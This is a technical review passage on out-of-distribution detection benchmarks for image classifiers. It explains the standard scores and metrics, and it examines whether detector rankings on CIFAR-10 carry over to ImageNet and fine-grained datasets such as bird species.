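# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection: from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to fine-grained data

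## How out-of-distribution detectors are built and tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input belongs to none of the classes that a classifier learned in training. Ordinary image classifiers can't do this on their own, because they assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a classifier has learned 100 species of birds and receives a photograph of a sparrow from a 101st species. The streaked breast and short bill produce much the same internal signals as those of a sparrow on the list, so the classifier gives that sparrow's name with, say, 97% confidence, and nothing in the answer distinguishes it from a correct one. In *Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mixup Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) created this situation by training on about half of the species in a public bird dataset and keeping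 the rest for the test. Established detectors had trouble with it.

A classifier's confidence is not much help on its own for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

A detector works alongside the classifier. It computes a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$, accepts the image as known (in-distribution, or ID) if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise rejects it as unknown (out-of-distribution). In practice, an image counts as known if its true class is on the classifier's list. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second edition of a benchmark suite for such detectors, that even the founding papers had never formally defined "out-of-distribution".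 They proposed that a source of images is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the training source has almost none. Under either definition, a lorry and a sparrow species missing from a bird classifier's list are equally out-of-distribution, although one would expect the lorry to be easier to detect.

A second research community works on nearly the same problem and calls it open-set recognition. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first edition of the suite, describes the two fields as differing only in how they test detectors. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten digits and using the other four as unknowns (a held-out-class split). OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and take their unknowns from another.

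Testing a detector on another dataset introduces new classes (semantic shift), but usually also differences in appearance, such as camera, resolution or cropping (covariate shift). The detector may react to either. Holding out classes from the same dataset leaves mostly semantic shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran each field's methods on the other's tests and found that methods that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other.

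### AUROC and FPR95

A detector can wrongly reject a known image or wrongly accept an unknown one, and moving the threshold to make one error less frequent makes the other more frequent. Two metrics summarise this trade-off.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted, with one point per threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

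FPR95 is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images. Lower is better. In a test with 20 known and 10 unknown images, the detector accepts 19 of the known images at this threshold. If it also accepts 4 of the unknown images, FPR95 is 40%. Setting the threshold requires only known images, which helps when a detector must be deployed before any unknown images are available.

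AUROC and FPR95 constrain each other only loosely. In the small test, the detector wrongly accepts four of the ten unknown images, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC depends on how the scores rank across the test's 200 pairs of one known and one unknown image. It is 57% if the four accepted unknowns score above every known image and the other six score above the one rejected known image. It is 98% if the four score just above the threshold and the other six score below every known image.

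"Positive" here means known, so a false positive is an unknown image that the detector accepts. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) instead treat unknown images as positive. Their FPR95 is a different quantity, the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags as unknown when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

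### The standard scores

Most of the detectors discussed here are post-hoc, meaning they use values computed by a classifier that has already been trained. The network's last layer outputs one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The layer before it outputs a feature vector $z(x)$, typically hundreds of numbers that summarise the image. In the formulas below, a higher score means "more likely known".

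The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the oldest of these scores and still the baseline. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the MSP is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that this number tends to be lower for unknown images than for known ones, which is all a detector needs. They did not claim that it measures confidence well, and the digit classifier's 91% on noise is their own counterexample.

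The maximum logit detector scores an image by its largest logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, without applying the softmax. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for this score because of how the softmax treats similar classes. Probabilities must add up to one, so an image that fits two similar classes splits its probability between them and gets a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), even if it is familiar. Suppose there are three classes, two of them sparrows. A known sparrow with logits (10, 10, 0) gets an MSP of 0.50, while an unknown bird with logits (5, 0, 0) gets 0.99. The maximum logit correctly ranks the known sparrow as more familiar, with a score of 10 against 5.

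In their experiments, the change barely raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten everyday classes, from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scenes, it raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. This second result is somewhat suspect because three of the five unknown sets behind it were synthetic noise or blobs. When the unknown images showed 69 other kinds of scenes, the closest the experiment came to a fine-grained test, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

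*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that unknown images tend to give flatter logits, and scores an image by the average gap between its largest logit and all the others. In the sparrow example, both birds would get an average gap of 5, so the look-alike problem partly returns. With a hundred classes, though, a single look-alike class would barely change the average.

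The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Strictly, this is the negative energy at temperature 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, and the two birds get 10.7 and 5.0. The logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for known images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between known and unknown images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score reduced average FPR95 over six unknown datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and on the house numbers it dropped slightly even though FPR95 improved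 from 48% to 36%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, leave the logits aside and measure distance in feature space. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, which records how features scatter around those averages. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

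$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(z(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where images of the same class already vary. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, this score alone had an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 68% for the MSP. Adding a small perturbation to the input and taking a weighted sum of scores over several network layers lowered it to 4%. The weights came from a regression on validation samples, so the 4% depends partly on tuning.

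Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on real features, and the features failed it. Their own method assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, stores those of the training images, and takes the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

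$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z^*(x) - z^*_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

where $z^*$ is a scaled vector and $k$ is 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29% and Mahalanobis distance 38%. The average hides a great deal. With house numbers as unknowns Mahalanobis distance was far ahead (9% against 28%), and on one set of scene photographs it was far behind (68% against 19%).

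Outlier exposure changes the training and leaves the score alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich collect auxiliary images from outside the known classes and add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal{U}, p(x'))\big]$$

The left-hand term rewards the right answer on a known image $x$ of class $y$. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's prediction on an auxiliary image $x'$, which pushes that prediction towards equal probability for every class. (This $\lambda$ is a weight, 0.5 in their image experiments, and is unrelated to the threshold.) For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and the average AUROC of the MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. However, the auxiliary images may resemble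 the unknowns in the test. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the method's success on the small benchmarks to this kind of overlap, and found that the method performed poorly on larger ones.

### One dataset known, the others unknown

Hendrycks and Gimpel also introduced the usual test method. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead reused existing datasets, training on one, which counted as known, and treating the test images of another as unknown. When the known images were digits, the unknown ones were letters, shrunken grey photographs and noise. When the known images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the unknown ones were scenes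 and noise. The method needs no new annotation, which probably explains much of its success.

AUROC in those image tests ranged from 85% to 99%. The same paper includes a less quoted experiment on text, in which the classifier learned 15 topics from a newsgroup collection and the other five served as unknowns. The MSP reached an AUROC of 75% in that experiment.

The table lists the most common datasets. The counts for ImageNet and the three fine-grained sets at the bottom come from *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026).

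| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 70,000 | 28 × 28 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 10 | about 630,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | everyday things: aeroplane, bird, cat, ship, truck and so on | 10 | 60,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday things, in narrower classes | 100 | 60,000 | 32 × 32 |
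| ImageNet-1k | objects, animals and plants | 1,000 | about 1.4 million | varies; 224 × 224 is a common input size |
| CUB-200 | bird species | 200 | 11,788 | varies |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft variants | 102 | 10,200 | varies |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 16,185 | varies |

CIFAR-10 puts all birds in one class and has 6,000 pictures per class. CUB-200 divides birds into 200 species, with about 59 pictures of each. When Zhang and colleagues introduced their mixup method, they tested it on bird images of 512 × 512 pixels, which have 256 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. Because 59 pictures per species are too few to train a large network from scratch, researchers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues point out that such a network may already have been trained on images much like the supposed unknowns.

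Some unknown images are harder to detect than others, so the OpenOOD suite sorts them into near-OOD and far-OOD. In the current edition, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels), which, like CIFAR-10, show particular objects. The far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, close-ups of textures, and Places365, which shows scenes. The first edition also used MNIST as a known dataset, with typed letters and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as its near-OOD sets. Fashion-MNIST counted as near because its pictures share a background style with MNIST's.

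Yang and colleagues define near-OOD sets as differing from the known set only in what they show, and far-OOD sets as also differing visibly in style. For the second edition of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found similarity of meaning too ambiguous a guide with ImageNet's thousand classes, so they grouped the unknown sets by how well existing detectors handled them. The far-OOD group now includes iNaturalist (wild species) and OpenImage-O (assorted web photographs), which the first edition had kept out of it. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. Because "near" can refer to either the content of the images or the performance of existing detectors, a good result on one near-OOD set is weak evidence about another that was labelled by a different rule.

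Early studies of out-of-distribution detection mostly used small datasets. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 articles from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, and MNIST in 56%. CIFAR-10 was the known dataset in 55 articles. Places365, whose images are far more varied, was the known dataset in one and a source of unknowns in eleven. The ten most popular sources include neither the full ImageNet nor any of the bird, aircraft or car datasets.

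The count stops in 2021, and researchers' choice of datasets has changed since. In January 2026 Krumpl and colleagues described ImageNet-1k as the default known dataset, with unknowns from SSB, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Places365 and a few others. For fine-grained tests, researchers now commonly hold out classes of CUB-200, FGVC-Aircraft or Stanford Cars, all three of which were built for classification rather than for detecting unknowns. CIFAR is also still in use. OpenOOD v1.5 dropped MNIST as a known dataset but kept CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 alongside two versions of ImageNet, and most of the scores described above became known through results on CIFAR-10.

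### Two kinds of granularity

In the first version of their mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguished "fine-grained" from "near-OOD" by separating two kinds of granularity in a test. One is how similar the known classes are to each other, and the other is how close the unknown images come to the nearest known class.

How similar the known classes are to each other and how close the unknowns are to them can vary separately. With CIFAR-10 known and SVHN unknown, the known classes are mostly far apart (a ship and a frog, for example), and SVHN's house numbers resemble none of them. Replacing SVHN with CIFAR-100 brings some unknowns closer, such as pickup trucks, which resemble the trucks in CIFAR-10. A classifier of bird species has known classes that are hard to tell apart. A photograph of a kitchen is far from all of them, while a bird species the classifier never learned is close.

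Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier test in which leopards counted as unknown for a classifier with a class "cat". Either labelling the leopard a cat or rejecting it may be right, depending on the application, so they consider the question ill-posed for a general benchmark. When the known classes are species or breeds, the training labels show how fine the distinctions should be, and the ambiguity largely disappears.

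Some researchers describe CIFAR against SVHN and scene photographs as perhaps the most common experiment in the field. Its known classes are coarse, and its unknown images are very different from them. The real applications these researchers have in mind, such as medical imaging and remote sensing, require fine distinctions both among known classes and between known and unknown ones. Moving from one setting to the other changes both kinds of granularity at once, and usually also the resolution, the number of classes and the number of images per class. A detector that scores well on CIFAR-10 and badly on birds may be failing for any of these reasons.

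## Comparisons across datasets: do detector rankings carry over?

Researchers who develop a detector on CIFAR-10 usually hope that its lead over other detectors will hold on harder data. Suppose detector A accepts 10% of the unknown images on CIFAR-10 and detector B accepts 20%. If A accepts 60% of the unknown images on a dataset of bird species and B accepts 80%, both perform much worse than they did on CIFAR-10, but A is still the better detector. If A accepts 80% of the unknown birds and B only 60%, the ranking is reversed, and the CIFAR-10 results would have led researchers to choose the worse detector for birds.

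Someone deciding whether a detector is good enough to deploy mostly needs to know how well it performs. Researchers, however, use small benchmarks largely to choose between methods, and a benchmark can be useful for that even if it misestimates how well each method performs, as long as it ranks them correctly.

### Sixteen pairs of small datasets

Rankings were unstable even among small datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran three popular detectors on 16 pairs of known and unknown datasets. The known dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and the unknown images came from the other two or from collections of faces, scenes and everyday objects. They left out pairs whose classes overlapped. They trained a ResNet-34 each time, and in the main comparison they gave the detectors no unknown images beforehand.

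Two of the detectors were the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Mahalanobis distance. The third was ODIN, a modification of the MSP that slightly perturbs the image and divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\hat{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\hat{x})/T}}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the perturbed image. Tajwar and colleagues then repeated everything with a tenth of the training images. The table gives the number of dataset pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

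| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues concluded that none of these detectors is inherently better than the others. I think the column for full training data supports that only weakly, unless "inherently better" means winning every time. Someone who chose Mahalanobis distance over the MSP based on one dataset pair would have been right on most of the others.

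The results in the column for a tenth of the data are harder to dismiss, because the images and the type of network are the same, yet Mahalanobis distance goes from usually beating ODIN to usually losing to it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 normally outputs 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and with a tenth of either CIFAR dataset they must all be estimated from 5,000 images.

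They tried to avoid this problem with a detector that doesn't use the matrix and instead averages the squared distances from a new image to stored images of each class. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs with little data, but on only 4 with full data.

This matters for fine-grained tasks because they tend to have few images per class. A tenth of CIFAR-100's training set is 50 images per class, and CUB-200 has about 59 per species, counting test images. The low-data results are probably the better guide to bird species, but researchers working on birds usually start from a pretrained network, which Tajwar and colleagues did not test.

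Tuning the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on unknown images made the reversal smaller but did not eliminate it. Mahalanobis distance then performed better in 11 of the 16 comparisons with the full data and in 6 with a tenth of the data.

Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show how a ranking of detectors can reverse. In each, a linear classifier and a distance-based classifier both classify the known points perfectly. In the first dataset, the unknown points lie far from all known points and far from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from its boundary, so the MSP is higher for every unknown point than for any known one, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second dataset, the unknown points lie close to the boundary, next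 to a few stray known points. The MSP now reaches 100%, while the distance detector falls to 32.5% because of the strays.

These examples prove that no ranking can hold for every conceivable set of unknowns, but we can't infer from them how often rankings change between real datasets.

### Larger datasets and more classes

All of those images were tiny. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) had already tested detectors on ImageNet-1K and on Places-434, a set of 434 kinds of scene. It graded its tests by difficulty. Random noise, on which earlier researchers had commonly tested the same detectors, was the easiest, and images from the other large dataset were of intermediate difficulty. Each test used 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images, spread evenly over their classes. The paper also used a significance test to decide which detectors were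 worse than the best one, which many later rankings don't do.

In *MOS*, Huang and Li measured how the MSP deteriorates as the number of known classes grows. They trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, from 50 up to the full 1,000, with 700 training images per class. Their unknown images were plants from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes, and textures. The average FPR95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000.

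The experiment tested only one detector, so it measures that detector's performance, not how detectors rank. The number of images per class stayed fixed, so differences in that number can't explain the drop in performance. But fifty classes drawn at random from ImageNet are mostly unlike each other, while the full thousand include many breeds of dog. The similarity between classes therefore rises with the number of classes, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

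In Huang and Li's main comparison, with all 1,000 classes known, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 62%, against 79% for the MSP. Tajwar and colleagues found the opposite ranking on 14 of their 16 small pairs. The number of classes may well explain the difference, but the two studies also used different networks and trained them differently.

The ranking of Mahalanobis distance and the MSP also reversed between datasets. Mahalanobis distance accepted 52% of the unknown images and the MSP 83% when the images were textures, but the figures were 96% and 64% when they were plants. A test on textures alone would therefore have favored Mahalanobis distance, which was worse on average. Other rankings were more consistent. ODIN and the energy score had a lower average FPR95 than the MSP (73% and 71% against 77%), although the energy score was slightly worse than the MSP on plants.

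In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset. Krumpl and colleagues obtained yet another ranking on industrial images. The lack of a single winner is by itself rather weak evidence that rankings don't carry over, because with so many methods, the top one can change between datasets even if the overall ranking barely changes.

### Does the network matter more than the dataset?

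Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about twenty scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They ranked the scores within each test and used a statistical procedure to find the group of scores they couldn't distinguish from the best.

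They ran the comparison on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after pretraining on other data. They sorted the unknown datasets into near, mid and far by measuring distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. These labels don't match OpenOOD's. For CIFAR-10, SVHN is far-OOD in OpenOOD but mid here.

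Their metrics also differ from those in the other studies. They used the area under a risk-coverage curve and a newer variant of it, which measure how many failures get through as the system accepts more images. In the tests on unknown images, they left out known images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve any score's results.

On the convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best detectors when the unknown images were close to the training data. As the unknowns became more distant and the classes more numerous, scores based on feature geometry did best. One of these measures how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. Another, which did especially well on Tiny ImageNet, compares the features with those typical of each class.

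The best detectors were largely different on the transformer. A score based on the size of the network's gradients did well at all three distances, as did a score that measures how badly a compressed model of the known features reconstructs the features of a new image. The gradient score improved as the number of classes grew, while the reconstruction score was stronger with few classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to how the two networks arrange their features. In the convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, images of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages are evenly spread, so comparing an image with the class averages works well. The fine-tuned transformer has looser classes, so the averages describe them less accurately. They conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the score is.

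They also found that a single ordinary run of the network lost its lead over Monte Carlo dropout roughly in line with the growing number of known classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times (here 50) on each image, with random units switched off, and combines the predictions. Judged by each approach's best result on each unknown dataset, the single run was ahead on seven of eight datasets when CIFAR-10 was known, four of eight for both versions of CIFAR-100, and none for Tiny ImageNet. The margins were mostly small, around 2 or 3% on Tiny ImageNet, but a researcher who tried dropout only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded it.

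None of the known datasets in that comparison is fine-grained in the way a set of bird species is, and the largest has 200 classes of small images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that the results may not transfer to larger networks. They also did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining data included the "unknown" categories.

### An audit of seventeen known datasets

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, covering seven detectors on 17 known datasets. These include small benchmarks such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as well as ImageNet, fine-grained datasets of birds, pets and food, and datasets of satellite images, clip art and line drawings.

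The audit uses vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the known classes. CLIP, for example, places images and text in one space. To build a bird classifier, the researchers put each species name into a phrase such as "a photo of a [species]" and use the similarity between an image and each phrase as a logit. The network stays the same when the known classes change, so differences in training can't explain a reversal in detector rankings, as they might between Tajwar's study and Huang and Li's.

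Four of the seven detectors are familiar: the MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance. Since nobody trains on labelled images here, Mahalanobis distance uses class averages computed from the model's own guesses. The other three come from work on vision-language models:

- MCM takes the largest softmax probability, like the MSP, but at a much higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities.
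- GL-MCM adds the same kind of evidence from patches of the image.
- NegLabel compares the image with the known class names and also with about 10,000 other words from WordNet, a large dictionary database. An image that fits those other words better is probably unknown.

De la Jara and colleagues used two kinds of test. A native test pairs a known dataset with the unknown images that OpenOOD v1.5 assigns to it. The reference-shift tests pair known datasets that lack an official suite with the same unknown images, taken from the sets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. Keeping the unknown images fixed makes it easier to see the effect of changing the known dataset. But the researchers did not remove unknown images whose categories overlap with the known ones, because the shared sets lack the labels needed to do so. For that reason, they call the reference-shift tests stress tests.

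The table shows FPR95 in per cent for nine of the 17 datasets, with CLIP as the model. The CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet rows are native tests, and the rest are reference-shift tests. The columns are ordered from the best detector on CIFAR-10 to the worst, so if the numbers in a row don't rise from left to right, the detector ranking on that dataset differs from the one on CIFAR-10.

| Known dataset | Max. logit | Mahalanobis | MCM | GL-MCM | MSP | NegLabel | Energy |
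|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 39 | 83 | 68 | 87 | 89 | 78 |
| MNIST | 24 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 70 | 33 |
| ImageNet-200 | 47 | 84 | 34 | 27 | 36 | 32 | 95 |
| ImageNet-1K | 75 | 96 | 61 | 51 | 68 | 47 | 97 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 2 | 23 | 47 | 77 | 2 | 21 |
| Food-101 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 50 |
| Oxford Pets | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 34 | 0 | 22 |
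| EuroSAT (satellite) | 61 | 0 | 98 | 88 | 98 | 38 | 22 |

Each of the seven detectors accepts more than 80% of the unknown images on at least one of the 17 datasets. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average rate, 35%, but accepts 96% on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel has the lowest maximum rate, 89%, on CIFAR-100.

NegLabel is the clearest case of a method that suits the benchmark researchers usually test it on. De la Jara and colleagues report that its FPR95 is 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. Although the method is supposed to choose extra words to suit the known classes, 89.5 to 93% of the words it chose for other datasets were the same as for ImageNet. Those words cover the kinds of things that appear as unknowns for ImageNet, and they help little in separating a handwritten digit from a typed letter.

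The MNIST result needs some caution because CLIP classified only 38% of the digits correctly. A conventional network trained on MNIST rarely makes a mistake, so this test is very different from the MNIST benchmarks of the early papers. The audit's implementation is less of a concern, because on an older set of unknowns for ImageNet, its versions of MCM and NegLabel had FPR95 values of 42.7% and 26.0%, close to the published 43.9% and 25.4%.

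In the same check, replacing the older unknown images with OpenOOD's current ones raises MCM's figure from 43% to 60% and NegLabel's from 26% to 46%, but their order doesn't change.

De la Jara and colleagues then compared the five detectors that need only the known class names on CLIP and two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They used 13 units (single datasets, plus one group of drawing and photo styles counted as one). The best detector changed with the model in 7 of the 13 units. On CIFAR-10, for example, the maximum logit was best with CLIP and SigLIP2, and MCM was best with PE-Core. The best detector was usually clear. In 33 of the 39 combinations of unit and model, the same detector came out best in more than 95% of resamplings of the images.

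The averages are more stable than those counts suggest. Over the 13 units, the maximum logit had the lowest average FPR95 of the five detectors on all three models: 41% on CLIP, 31% on SigLIP2 and 27% on PE-Core. This makes it a reasonable choice among the five when nothing is known about the task. It still did badly on ImageNet-1K with CLIP, where it accepted about 75% of unknown images, compared with about 53% for GL-MCM.

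De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to detectors using different parts of the logits, and they propose accepting an image only if it looks typical on three scores at once. With CLIP, this cut the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 30 points to 3, but they had developed the method on smaller samples of the same five tasks. When they applied it to MCM on the two other models without adjusting anything, the averages improved but five of the ten individual results got worse.

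### Rank correlations with CIFAR-10

Counting how often the top detector changes is a crude way to compare rankings, whereas a rank correlation uses the whole order. It is 1 when the detectors rank identically on two datasets, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Published correlations between CIFAR and larger benchmarks are hard to find, but the audit's table has the data needed to compute them.

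The first step in comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-1K is to rank the seven detectors on each dataset from lowest FPR95 (rank 1) to highest. MCM and GL-MCM tie on CIFAR-10, so each gets a rank of 3.5.

| Detector | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on ImageNet-1K | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| MCM | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| GL-MCM | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
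| MSP | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| NegLabel | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Energy | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 60.5. Spearman's formula for $n$ detectors then gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 60.5}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.08$$

and a small correction for the tie makes it −0.09. CIFAR-10 told us nothing about the order of these detectors on ImageNet-1K, apart from the energy score being last on both. The same calculation for the other datasets in the table gives the following values.

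| Known dataset | Rank correlation with CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.54 |
| Food-101 | 0.45 |
| CUB-200 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT | −0.05 |
| ImageNet-1K | −0.09 |

Detector rankings are quite similar across the small benchmarks, but they carry over much less well to other datasets. This would explain how results could look consistent within a literature built on MNIST and CIFAR.

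However, with only seven detectors, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only MNIST's does. A single detector can also change the result a lot. Without NegLabel, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and CUB-200 rises from 0.28 to 0.62, while the one between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K reaches only 0.12. I would therefore put some weight on the poor agreement with ImageNet-1K and very little on the exact figure for CUB-200.

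The correlations also describe detectors on CLIP. Classifiers trained for their task may behave differently, and at least one result suggests they do. On ImageNet-1K, the audit has the MSP ahead of the maximum logit (68% against 75%), whereas Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues recommended the maximum logit because it did better than the MSP with many classes. Wang, Vaze and Han also found that methods good at one field's tests tend to be good at the other's, which is more hopeful than these numbers.

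### Why the birds were easy

Detection can be easy even when the known classes look very much alike. On CUB-200, which has 200 similar-looking bird species, the maximum logit, Mahalanobis distance and NegLabel each accept only about 2% of the unknown images. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are plainly different, they accept 15%, 17% and 36%. This contradicts the simplest explanation of why small benchmarks mislead, which is that detection gets hard once the known classes look alike. The CUB-200 result isn't specific to CLIP, since with all the test images included, the maximum logit accepts 3% on CLIP and about 2% on each of the other two models. For all three detectors, pet breeds are easier still, and dishes of food are nearly as easy as birds.

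Overlap between the known and unknown categories is unlikely to explain this. If some images labeled unknown did show birds from the known categories, a good detector would accept them as known, and its FPR95 would rise.

The more likely explanation is that most of the unknown images look nothing like birds. A photograph of a chair matches none of the 200 species names well, so its largest logit is low. The similarity between species doesn't matter here, because the detector only has to separate the chair from all of them.

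The MSP performs badly on the same images, with an FPR95 of 77%, because when a known sparrow fits several sparrow names, the model splits the probability among them and the sparrow scores no higher than the chair. Fine-grained known classes therefore made detection hard for one common detector, but not in general.

MCM accepted 10% of the unknown images from iNaturalist but 47% of those from SSB-hard, a set that OpenOOD takes from other ImageNet categories. Established detectors performed poorly in the experiment by Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, where the unknowns were also bird species. The choice of unknowns can therefore make a bird-species benchmark one of the easiest available or one of the hardest.

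Comparing whole datasets can't alone show why detector rankings change. The classes, the images and the unknowns all differ between the CIFAR-10 row and the CUB-200 row, and any of these differences could explain the change in ranking.

De la Jara and colleagues partly isolated the effect of the number of classes by drawing random subsets of ImageNet's classes and testing each against the same unknown images. As the number of classes grew, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM, so a longer list of class names can change a ranking even when the model and the unknown images stay the same. But a longer list also contains more classes that look alike, as in Huang and Li's experiment, and the added class names may be closer to some of the unknown images. Separating these effects requires an experiment that controls how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones.

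## Experiments that vary how similar the unknown classes are

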